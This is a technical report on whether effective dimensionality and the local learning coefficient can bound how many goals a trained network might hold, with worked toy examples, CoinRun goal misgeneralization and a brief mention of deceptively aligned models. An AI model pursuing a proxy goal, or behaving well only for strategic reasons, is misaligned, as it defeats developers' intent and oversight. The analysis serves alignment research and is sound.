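# Effective Dimensionality and the Local Learning Coefficient as Bounds on a Neural Network's Possible Goals

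## What it means to bound the goals of a trained network

Effective dimensionality and the local learning coefficient measure the complexity of a trained neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and both measures estimate how many of those numbers the training data effectively determined. They belong to the study of generalisation, which asks why a network that did well on its training data also does well on new data. They also interest researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Two networks can behave identically in training and still pursue different goals afterwards, and a good measure of complexity might help researchers tell such networks apart, or at least bound the number of possible goals.

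### Weights, loss and bits

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a toy network could have two weights, a and b, and multiply its input x by a + b. Training draws inputs from the training distribution, which in this example yields +1 and −1 equally often, and the right answer always equals the input. The loss is the average penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is the squared error, the loss is (a + b − 1)². It is zero whenever a + b = 1, such as at a = 1, b = 0, at a = 0.5, b = 0.5, or at a = 7, b = −6.

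The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction of weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. For the toy network, they are 4 and 0. Raising a and b together increases the loss, but raising a while lowering b by the same amount does not change it. The second change is a flat direction, meaning a change of weights that leaves the loss on the training distribution almost unchanged. Like real networks, the toy network is also a singular model, meaning that different weights can give the same function.

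A language model outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token given a probability of 1/4 has a loss of two bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so n bits distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. If a fair coin decides the next token and the model gives heads a probability of 3/4, its average loss is about 1.21 bits per token. The correct probabilities would give a loss of 1 bit, so the KL divergence is about 0.21 bits.

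A prior is a probability distribution someone chooses before seeing the data, such as a bell curve over each weight. Priors can also be expressed in bits, because an efficient code assigns a three-bit label to an option with prior probability 1/8 and shorter labels to more likely options.

### What a goal could be

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. On this view, a network's goal need not be an object inside it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this view into a number. Its running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that it is after the cheese, adjusted for its level of competence, predicts its moves with an average log-probability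 of −0.50 (in natural logarithms), compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a single left-or-right choice. A mouse that always fled the cheese would also score 0.69, so interpreting the score also requires checking whether the mouse moved towards the cheese or away from it.

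*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. This definition doesn't require an internal representation of the goal or a desire for it, and it allows the same behaviour to be consistent with several goals.

A goal, then, is an objective that predicts a network's behaviour, including in situations that training never presented. Predicting behaviour in those new situations matters more than predicting it in training, because some very different objectives predict behaviour in training equally well. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions a related expectation from earlier work, that goal-directed models should adapt well to settings unlike their training.

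In the standard illustration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards only reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "reach the coin", "move right" and "go to the wall" all led to the same behaviour. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to "move right" rather than "go to the wall". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the case to explain how a model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training. A rival goal is an objective, such as "move right" here, that differs from the intended one but would have produced the same behaviour in training.

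Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem in general form in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) on every distribution of situations available for training. If the objectives also diverge badly on some other distribution, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may return an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. Their example is a model that judges whether code is correct, trained on labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" both score perfectly in training, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

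The result is hard to dispute, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the training method may return *any* optimal agent. It doesn't show how often training produces the wrong agent. If real training methods favour some solutions over others that perform equally well, simplicity is an obvious candidate for the reason.

### Three sets of functions

The question "How many goals could this network have?" is ambiguous because it can refer to three different sets of functions. The *expressible set* contains every function that the architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. The *fitting set* contains the expressible functions that do well on the training data. The *candidate set* contains the functions that this particular trained network might be computing, given what an observer has measured about it.

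A polynomial example adapted from Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how these sets differ. A polynomial of degree 15, which has 16 coefficients, is fitted to ten data points on a straight line. The expressible set contains every curve up to degree 15. The fitting set is smaller but still infinite, because the ten points fix only ten of the sixteen degrees of freedom. This leaves a six-dimensional family of curves, many of which swing wildly between the points. If the fitting procedure also penalises coefficients more heavily for higher powers of x, it will return a curve very close to the straight line. An observer who knows about the penalty then has a tiny candidate set, even though the fitting set has not changed. Wilson argues, about prediction, that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions can generalise well. Applied to goals,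 the same reasoning implies that the size of an architecture is poor evidence about the goals of any one network trained on it.

The candidate set depends on what the observer knows. For an observer who knows only the training loss, it is the same as the fitting set. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress in *You Are What You Eat* that this set can contain networks which solve the problem in qualitatively different ways and so generalise differently. For a developer who has the weights, only one candidate remains in principle, because the weights fix the function exactly. But the developer cannot list that function's outputs on inputs nobody has run, and testing will not solve this. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post that introduces the local learning coefficient to alignment researchers, describes the number of inputs needed to constrain behaviour meaningfully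 as "astronomical". Complexity measures would fall between these two cases, as summary numbers that narrow the candidates without requiring anyone to work out the whole function.

This report uses *goal capacity*, a nonstandard term, for the base-2 logarithm of the number of behaviourally distinct objectives a network could still have, given what the observer knows about it. Two objectives are behaviourally distinct if they would lead to different behaviour in at least one situation. Doubling every score in a utility function changes no choices, so the original and doubled functions count as one objective. With the three CoinRun objectives listed earlier, goal capacity after training is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Moving the coin rules out "reach the coin" and leaves two objectives, or one bit. A further test that separates the wall from the rightward direction leaves one objective, which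 reduces goal capacity to zero.

That zero depends on which candidate goals are listed, and somebody can always add another, such as "move right, except in levels with more than nine enemies". Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* by asking how one would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under n minutes. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. An experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the worry that goals do not come in discrete units. They trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. The objectives consistent with that training form a spectrum, from wanting shields only while monsters are present to wanting them always. In 200-step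 episodes, the agent's behavior fell in the middle of that spectrum.

A count of goals means little until we specify a range of situations and a tolerance for small differences. This limitation matters less for an upper bound than for an exact count, because if we assign each function the one objective that predicts it best, there cannot be more objectives than functions, however finely we distinguish the objectives.

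### The naive count

The crudest upper bound comes from file size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released a family of openly available language models, one of which has 6.9 billion weights and went through about 300 billion tokens of training text. At 16 bits per weight the file holds

6.9 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits,

so there are at most 2 to that power distinct networks of this shape, a number about 33 billion digits long. Goal capacity is therefore at most 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. For comparison, an objective written as an English sentence of 200 characters, at eight bits each, takes 1,600 bits (though such a sentence leans on everything its reader already knows). The bound has room for some 70 million sentences of that length and excludes nothing that anyone is worried about.

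The bound is also loose, because many files compute the same function. The toy network, for example, computed the same function at a = 1, b = 0 as at a = 7, b = −6. Training also seems unable to store 16 bits of information in each weight. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. Storage levelled off at around 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored no information.

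Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises two earlier estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for its own family of transformers (the standard architecture of language models) on random labels. Applied to 6.9 billion weights, these rates give between 5 and 28 billion bits. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the capacity table of Morris and colleagues had about 6.9 million weights, a thousandth as many. These experiments also measure how much random data training can store, not how many functions the network might compute. Still, even the lowest figure leaves 2 to the power of five billion possibilities.

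### The argument to be tested

The hope is that a better measure of complexity will lower the bound much further. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe a model's complexity as the amount of information about the dataset that its parameters encode. A network may reach a given loss by memorising examples, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. They suggest that a measurement that distinguishes the two would help predict how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The speaker in the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* likens the learning coefficient to the length of a program, meaning the number of bits needed to specify what the network has learned.

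*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* addresses goals more explicitly by discussing whether one could distinguish a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only for strategic reasons, from a model that is what it appears to be. It claims only that two models with different learning coefficients differ qualitatively. If the coefficients are equal, the models may or may not differ.

To get from there to a bound on goals takes four premises:

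1. The measure is estimated correctly for the network in question.
2. The measure bounds the network's description length, the number of bits needed to state its behaviour to a given accuracy under an agreed code.
3. A short description excludes rival goals.
4. What holds on the training data holds elsewhere.

If all four claims are true, a low estimate means that few rival goals remain. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, a perfect estimator would establish the first claim without supporting the third.

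The third premise raises a problem, because a limit on length removes long objectives before short ones, and the intended objective may not be among the short ones. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents pick up to be easier to learn than the intended objective, partly because the proxies may depend on simpler features. For example, "move right" is arguably simpler than "reach the coin". A tight enough limit on bits could therefore keep the proxy and exclude the goal that the designers wanted.

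A small change to the toy network shows what the fourth assumes. Suppose the network takes a second input, z, and outputs ax + bz, and z is 0 throughout training. The loss is now (a − 1)², with curvatures 2 and 0, so training again fixes one direction and leaves one flat. In the original network, moving along the flat direction never changed the function. Here it changes b, which has no effect during training but affects the output whenever z is nonzero. The number of fixed directions is one in both cases. It is low in the original network because many weight settings produce the same function, and in the altered network because the training data do not determine how the network responds to z, which differs for every value of b.

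## Effective dimensionality from the curvature of the loss

In the toy networks it was easy to count the directions that training had fixed, because one curvature was clearly positive and the other was exactly zero. The curvatures of a real network come in all sizes, and many are tiny without being zero. Effective dimensionality deals with this by counting softly. If μ₁, …, μ_k are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of a network with k weights, and α is a positive threshold, then

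N_eff = Σᵢ μᵢ / (μᵢ + α).

A direction with curvature far above α adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction with curvature far below α adds almost 0. If the curvature equals α, the direction adds one half. For example, a network with four weights might have these curvatures:

| Curvature | Contribution at α = 1 | Contribution at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
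| 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| **N_eff** | **2.41** | **2.99** |

At α = 0.001 the total is 3.91. The network is the same in all three cases, so a value of N_eff means little without its α, and anyone can get a smaller value by raising the threshold. Anyone using the measure therefore needs a reason to choose a particular threshold.

### MacKay's interpretation

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, gave such a reason while studying how to fit curves to noisy data. His prior gives each weight a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/α, so a large α expresses a strong expectation that the weights are small. In a direction where the data contribute curvature μ, the variance after seeing the data is 1/(μ + α). The data have removed a fraction μ/(μ + α) of the original variance, which is that direction's contribution to N_eff. With α = 1 and μ = 9, the variance falls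 from 1 to 0.1 and the direction contributes 0.9.

The same fraction scales the estimate of the weight. If the value that best fits the data alone is 2, the most probable value after combining data and prior is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Where μ is far below α, the estimate stays close to zero because the data constrain the weight much less than the prior does. MacKay therefore interprets the sum as the number of parameters that the data have determined well.

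In this framework, which MacKay credits to Gull and Skilling, one can also use the data to choose α. The most probable α is N_eff divided by the sum of the squared fitted weights. In one demonstration, MacKay fitted 37 noisy points with 60 bump-shaped functions. At α = 6,000 the curve was too smooth to follow the points, and at a very small α it oscillated to fit the noise. The most probable value, 2.5, gave a sensible curve even though the model had more coefficients than data points.

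MacKay's curvatures come from the total loss over all the data, so N_eff grows with more data. In the first toy network, the average loss had a curvature of 4, so the total loss over n examples has a curvature of 4n. If the squared error is in units of the noise and α = 1, N_eff is 0.8 after one example and 0.998 after a hundred. It never exceeds 1, because these examples constrain only the sum of the two weights.

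Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove a related limit for linear models. When a model has more weights (k) than training examples (n), at least k − n directions in weight space keep exactly their prior variance. N_eff is therefore at most n, which is a large reduction when weights greatly outnumber examples. The limit gives no reduction for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, which trained on about 43 tokens per weight, and Wilson notes that large language models often don't have more parameters than data. For such models, only the measured curvatures could give a low N_eff.

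### Double descent

Maddox and colleagues applied the measure to modern networks to explain double descent. As a network gets wider, its loss on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again. The second fall comes after the network is large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly. The number of weights cannot explain this pattern because it only increases with width.

In their main experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, at many widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, too many to write out, so they used the Lanczos method, which needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector at a time and finds the largest eigenvalues early. They ran it for 100 steps to get approximately the 100 largest eigenvalues, then put those into the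 formula for N_eff.

Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, N_eff and the test loss both fell as width increased. Their correlation was 0.94 among networks with a training loss below 0.1. In a second set of convolutional networks, which varied in depth as well as width, it was 0.93. The pattern doesn't hold for networks too small to fit the data, which can have a low N_eff because they have learned little.

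The proposed explanation is that a network which can only just fit its training data needs precise weights, so small changes in many directions spoil the fit. A wider network can fit the data in more ways, so flat solutions take up more of the weight space and training finds them more easily. Maddox and colleagues report the same behaviour in linear regression with 200 data points, 20 informative features and a growing number of pure-noise features.

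The case for N_eff is weaker than these correlations suggest. The experiments also included the path-norm, which depends only on the sizes of the weights. It is the square root of the network's summed outputs when every weight is squared and every input is one. Its logarithm correlated with generalisation about as well as N_eff did. Across three sets of networks and three measures of generalisation, it had the higher correlation in six of nine comparisons, including all three for networks trained with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted. Maddox and colleagues still prefer N_eff because it can be interpreted in terms of what the data determined, and because they found the path-norm sensitive to experimental details. That's reasonable, but many quantities can correlate with test loss when the networks differ only in width and depth.

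The estimate is also unreliable as an upper bound because it sums only 100 terms, each below 1, and so cannot exceed 100 for any network. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the small eigenvalues biases the estimate, but expect the effect to be negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on α. In a network with ten million weights, curvatures of one thousandth of α add only 0.001 each, but together they add about 10,000. The omission would be harmless if a wide gap separated a few large eigenvalues from a mass of zeros, but later work on large models has found no such gap. The paper's appendix on training and eigenvalues gives no α for the ResNet runs, so a reader cannot estimate the missing part. This may not matter much for following a trend across widths, but it matters for bounding goals, because leaving out terms can only make the estimate too low.

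### From directions to guarantees

Five years later, Wilson was using effective dimensionality mainly for intuition. He states that it is not itself a generalisation bound, although such bounds can incorporate it. A generalisation bound guarantees, for example, that the error rate on new data is below some figure with 95 per cent probability. Wilson does argue that the connection between flatness and generalisation is more than a coincidence, partly because flat solutions are easier to compress, but he adds that flatness isn't the only influence on generalisation.

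N_eff also isn't a bound on goals, because it counts directions rather than bits. With α = 1, a direction with curvature 100 and a direction with curvature 1,000,000 each add about 1 to N_eff. But the data determine the weight to within about 0.1 in the first direction and about 0.001 in the second, and stating a weight a hundred times more precisely takes about 6.6 extra bits. Two networks with nearly the same N_eff can therefore have quite different description lengths, so the second premise, that the measure bounds description length, doesn't hold for N_eff alone.

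### The rescaling objection

A more basic objection is that N_eff can change even when the network's function stays the same. Consider a network with two weights that outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x). The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the only training input is x = 1 and the correct output is 1. For positive weights, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1.

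The settings (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) all satisfy this, and they give the same output for every x. At any such minimum the two curvatures are 2(w₁² + w₂²) and 0. The larger one is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). With α = 100, N_eff is 0.04 at (1, 1), 0.67 at (10, 0.1) and above 0.99 at (100, 0.01). These differences in N_eff cannot correspond to a difference in goals, because all three settings behave identically.

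In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this for ReLU networks in general. Multiplying one layer by a positive number c and dividing another by c changes the Hessian but not the function. In a network with several layers, suitable factors raise nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues above any chosen level, with at most as many exceptions as there are weights in the smallest layer. The paper is about the largest eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues, but the result also applies to N_eff. For any threshold, rescaling can bring N_eff close to the number of directions with nonzero curvature, minus those exceptions.

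The paper also points out that curvature depends on the choice of coordinates. Writing a weight as w = 10u and treating u as the adjustable number makes the curvature 100 times larger, although only the notation has changed.

Under MacKay's interpretation, the change of notation does not affect the count. If w has prior variance 1/α, then u has one hundredth of that variance, so its threshold is 100α. The curvature and the threshold grow by the same factor, so μ/(μ + α) stays the same. MacKay defines his count in coordinates that make the prior equally strong in every direction. Stretching or rotating the axes leaves the count unchanged, but some other changes of coordinates can alter it. *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (MacKay, 1998) compares two ways of writing models whose parameters are probabilities, and shows that quadratic approximations depend on the choice and that a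 better choice can improve them.

Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian depends on the parameterisation, so they compare only models with the same one. This excludes changes of notation but not rescaling, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two settings of the same weights in the same parameterisation.

Another reply is based on how training works. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that the same rescaling can turn a small nonzero gradient into one of any size, so the argument would count equally against gradient descent, which obviously works. Wilson notes that gradient descent and penalties on large weights also depend on the parameterisation. In the two-weight network, for example, a small penalty on w₁² + w₂² favours (1, 1) over every other pair of positive weights whose product is 1, and (1, 1) is also the flattest of those settings. Ordinary training may therefore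 avoid the extreme cases that Dinh and colleagues construct.

This reply is fair for comparing networks from similar training runs. It is less useful for bounding goals, because anyone with access to the weights could rescale them after training, which would change N_eff but leave the goals the same.

Other researchers have changed the measure to cancel the effect of rescaling. Weighting curvature by the size of the weights can do this. In the two-weight network, for example, the curvature along w₁ is 2w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 2 at every minimum. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed an early measure with this kind of invariance. The measures in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) don't change when one rescales whole layers. They also don't change when one rescales individual neurons, unless the neuron is just before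 the measured layer. Multiplying that neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number can still change them. Invariance doesn't settle which measure to use because, according to *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), measures that satisfy the same invariance requirement can still differ in how closely they track generalisation.

One could also measure properties of the function itself. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) applies the rescaling to a two-layer ReLU classifier. This changed the eigenvalues but not the predictions or the relationship between the steepest directions and the boundary separating the classes. The paper's own measure depends on how simple that boundary is, so rescaling doesn't change it. This approach seems better for bounding goals, because two networks that compute the same function should get the same bound.

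### Flat to second order

N_eff also relies on a quadratic approximation, which treats the loss near a minimum as a bowl whose shape depends only on the second derivatives. Course notes by Murray and Onken (2020) explain that a large dataset confines the plausible weights to a region small enough for this approximation to be accurate, provided the model has a fixed number of identifiable parameters, meaning that the data can in principle determine each one. Singular models don't meet this condition.

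The simplest failure is a loss of w⁴. Its second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so N_eff counts the direction as completely undetermined. But the loss does rise, and it stays below 0.0001 only while w is between −0.1 and 0.1. For a loss of w² the corresponding range is −0.01 to 0.01. The data constrain w less tightly in the quartic case, but they still constrain it, whereas along a truly flat direction w could take any value. N_eff gives the quartic direction and the truly flat one the same contribution of zero. (On an exactly quadratic loss, the usual estimator of the local learning coefficient returns half of N_eff, with a threshold set by the sampler, so the two measures part ways in cases like this one.)

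This happens in networks because they multiply weights together. Suppose a network outputs w₁w₂x, the input is always 1, and the right answer is 0. The loss is (w₁w₂)². At (1, 0) the curvatures are 0 and 2, so N_eff is 2/3 when α = 1. At (0, 0) the network computes the same function, but both curvatures are zero and N_eff is 0 for every α. But moving both weights from 0 to 0.5 changes the output from 0 to 0.25 and raises the loss. Adding examples doesn't correct the count at (0, 0), because each one adds zero curvature.

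## The local learning coefficient

At (0, 0), the network in the last example had no curvature in any direction, yet its loss rose when both weights moved. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, reflects this rise because it depends on volumes instead of second derivatives. It measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" becomes stricter. The statistician Sumio Watanabe proved the underlying law for whole models when he founded singular learning theory. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network.

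### The volume law

Let w* be a setting of the weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, the multiplicity m is a positive integer, and c is a positive constant. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and dividing the tolerance by 16 divides the volume by 16^λ, which is 4 if λ = 1/2 and 256 if λ = 2. A small λ therefore means that many nearby weight settings do almost as well as w*, even under a strict tolerance.

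We can also express the law in bits. Singling out the low-loss region within the ball takes log₂(volume of the ball / V(ε)) bits, and Lau and colleagues point out that halving a small tolerance ε adds about λ bits. The total number of bits also depends on m and c.

The multiplicity usually matters less than λ because logarithms change slowly. For example, when ε falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, log(1/ε) only doubles, while ε^(1/2) falls by a factor of about 32.

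The constant c includes everything else, such as the size of the ball and the steepness of the loss, and the LLC leaves it out. Multiplying the loss by a million has the same effect on the region as dividing the tolerance by a million. It leaves λ unchanged but adds about 20λ bits at every small tolerance, or about 20 million bits for a network with λ = 1,000,000. So λ alone does not bound description length at a fixed tolerance, for much the same reason that N_eff does not. The λ term dominates the total only when ε is very small compared with the curvatures.

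### Four small volumes

Two-weight examples show how the exponents arise. Let u and v be the distances of the two weights from their values at w*, and let both range from −1 to 1. (Using a square instead of a ball changes c but not λ.)

For the bowl u² + v², the region where u² + v² < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the exponent of ε is 1.

**The valley (u + v)²** is the loss of the first toy network, which multiplied its input by a + b. The loss is below ε where |u + v| < √ε, which is a diagonal strip. The strip's area within the square is 4√ε − ε, so λ = 1/2. The loss doesn't change along the strip, so only the strip's width shrinks as ε decreases.

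For the product loss u²v², the condition is |uv| < √ε, which describes a cross-shaped region around the two axes. Its area is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2, but the second term contains a logarithm, so m = 2. The extra volume comes from the crossing point, where the two arms of the cross are widest. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same loss to introduce the multiplicity.

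For the bowl u² + v⁴, the region where the function is below ε extends to √ε in u and ε^(1/4) in v, so its area is about 3.5 ε^(3/4). The quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to λ and the quartic direction contributes 1/4.

| Excess loss | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 100 |
| u² + v⁴ | 3/4 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.0035 | 32 |
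| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.0399 | 9.8 |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.224 | 5.9 |

The last row shows how measuring λ at practical tolerances can mislead. If the exponent is 1/2, reducing ε a hundredfold should divide the area by about 10, but the product's area falls only by a factor of 5.9. Fitting a pure power law to those two areas would give an exponent of 0.39. The logarithm causes this error, which shrinks very slowly as ε falls.

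### Exact calculation

Watanabe's theory gives a way to calculate the LLC, λ, without finding any volumes. It uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The theorem guarantees new coordinates s₁, …, s_d in which the excess loss becomes a product of even powers s₁^(2k₁) ··· s_d^(2k_d), up to a positive factor that doesn't affect λ. The change of coordinates also stretches volumes by a factor proportional to |s₁^(h₁) ··· s_d^(h_d)|. λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) across all the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that reach this value together.

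Substituting u = s and v = st turns the bowl's loss into s²(1 + t²) and scales areas by |s|. For s, h = 1 and 2k = 2, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The product u²v² already has the right form, so h = 0 for both coordinates. Each gives (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Because the h's and k's are whole numbers, λ is always a rational number, although it need not be a multiple of 1/2.

Finding suitable coordinates is difficult for all but small models. For two weights, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give what they believe is the first algorithm that computes the exact value for any polynomial loss. It builds on an older rule that can be applied by hand. Each term uⁱvʲ in the loss gives a point (i, j) on a graph. The rule uses the smallest convex shape containing all these points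 and everything above and to the right of each. If the diagonal from the origin first meets this shape at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ, subject to a condition on repeated factors.

The rule confirms three of the values above. The bowl's points are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the line between them crosses the diagonal at (1, 1), so λ = 1. For u² + v⁴ the crossing is at (4/3, 4/3), so λ = 3/4. For u²v² the only point is (2, 2), so λ = 1/2. The valley (u + v)² shows why the condition is necessary. Its repeated factor violates the condition, and its terms u², 2uv and v² produce the same shape as the bowl, so the rule gives the wrong answer, 1. Replacing u + v with a single coordinate s turns the loss into s². The diagonal then meets the shape at (2, 2), and the rule gives the correct value, 1/2.

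Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied their algorithm to small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and whose activation functions are powers of their input. They found that adding a layer, which doesn't change the number of weights, can lower λ.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the curvature is positive in every direction. Near the minimum of a regular model with d weights, the loss is approximately ½(μ₁u₁² + … + μ_d u_d²), where the μ_i are the positive curvatures. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose half-widths are √(2ε/μ_i). Its volume is a constant times ε^(d/2), divided by the square root of the product of the μ_i. So λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvatures affect only c.

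In regular models, λ is therefore just half the weight count. It cannot distinguish one minimum from another. It becomes informative in singular models, where it can be lower. According to Levine, it is strictly lower whenever the best weights form a curve or surface instead of an isolated point. (In Bayesian statistics, λ replaces d/2 in the penalty for complexity.)

An isolated minimum can also have a low coefficient. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives an example in which the model picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. One coin lands heads with probability ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and the other with probability ½ + θ₂, and the data come from a fair coin. If θ₁ = 0, increasing θ₂ from zero makes one coin favour heads and the other favour tails by the same amount. The average number of heads stays the same, and only the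 spread changes, in proportion to θ₂². The loss is therefore approximately θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, so λ is 3/4 instead of the regular value of 1.

Watanabe's proof of the volume law assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. A network with ReLUs may not satisfy this, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. The link to Bayesian statistics also requires "relatively finite variance", which implies, among other things, that all the best weight settings make the same predictions on the data distribution. Lau and colleagues note that these conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and that it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

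### Why rescaling leaves λ unchanged

Rescaling the two-weight ReLU network changed its N_eff from 0.04 to more than 0.99 without changing its function. The LLC stays the same under this rescaling. Near (1, 1), the region where the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is below ε is a strip about 1.41√ε wide. Near (10, 0.1), the strip is about 0.2√ε wide, seven times narrower. Both widths are proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 at both settings, and the factor of seven changes only the constant c.

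The general proof by Lau and colleagues follows the same reasoning. Suppose a smooth map with a smooth inverse replaces the weights with new coordinates. The map stretches volumes by different amounts in different places, but close to w* the stretching factor stays between two positive numbers, c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). Constant factors don't affect the exponent that describes how the volume shrinks as ε goes to zero, so that exponent stays the same, although the volume at any particular ε can change.

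The map and its inverse must both be smooth. The map w = u³ is smooth and invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. Substituting it turns the loss w² into u⁶, which lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6.

### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

Although the Hessian doesn't determine λ, its rank R, the number of nonzero curvatures, limits the possible values. If w* is a local minimum of a network with d weights, then

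R/2 ≤ λ ≤ R/2 + (d − R)/4.

The lower bound is an established result. Near w*, there are smooth coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of R squares plus a function of the other d − R coordinates. This function is nonnegative because w* is a minimum. Wherever the excess loss is below ε, each of the R coordinates is therefore within √ε of zero, so the volume of this region is at most a constant times ε^(R/2), whatever the higher-order terms are.

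The upper bound comes from a proof in a forum post, and a volume argument confirms it. Let x stand for the R curved directions and y for the others. Consider a box in which each x is at most a√ε in size and each y is at most aε^(1/4), where a is a small fixed number. Within the box, terms such as x², xy² and y⁴ are at most constant multiples of a²ε, a³ε and a⁴ε respectively. A term such as y³ could be larger, of order ε^(3/4), but it cannot occur because it would take the loss below its minimum on one side of w*. The remaining terms are smaller still, so if a is small enough, every point in the box has excess loss below ε. V(ε) is therefore at least the volume of the box, which is proportional to ε^(R/2 + (d − R)/4), and λ cannot exceed that exponent.

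The rank alone can't give tighter bounds than these. The valley has R = 1 and d = 2, so the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4, and its λ is 1/2. The two-coin model has the same R and d, but its λ is 3/4. Kurumadani proves that, under certain independence conditions, λ = ½(R + (d − R)/q), where q is the lowest order at which the predictions respond to the remaining weights. This equals the upper bound when q = 2, and a larger q makes λ smaller.

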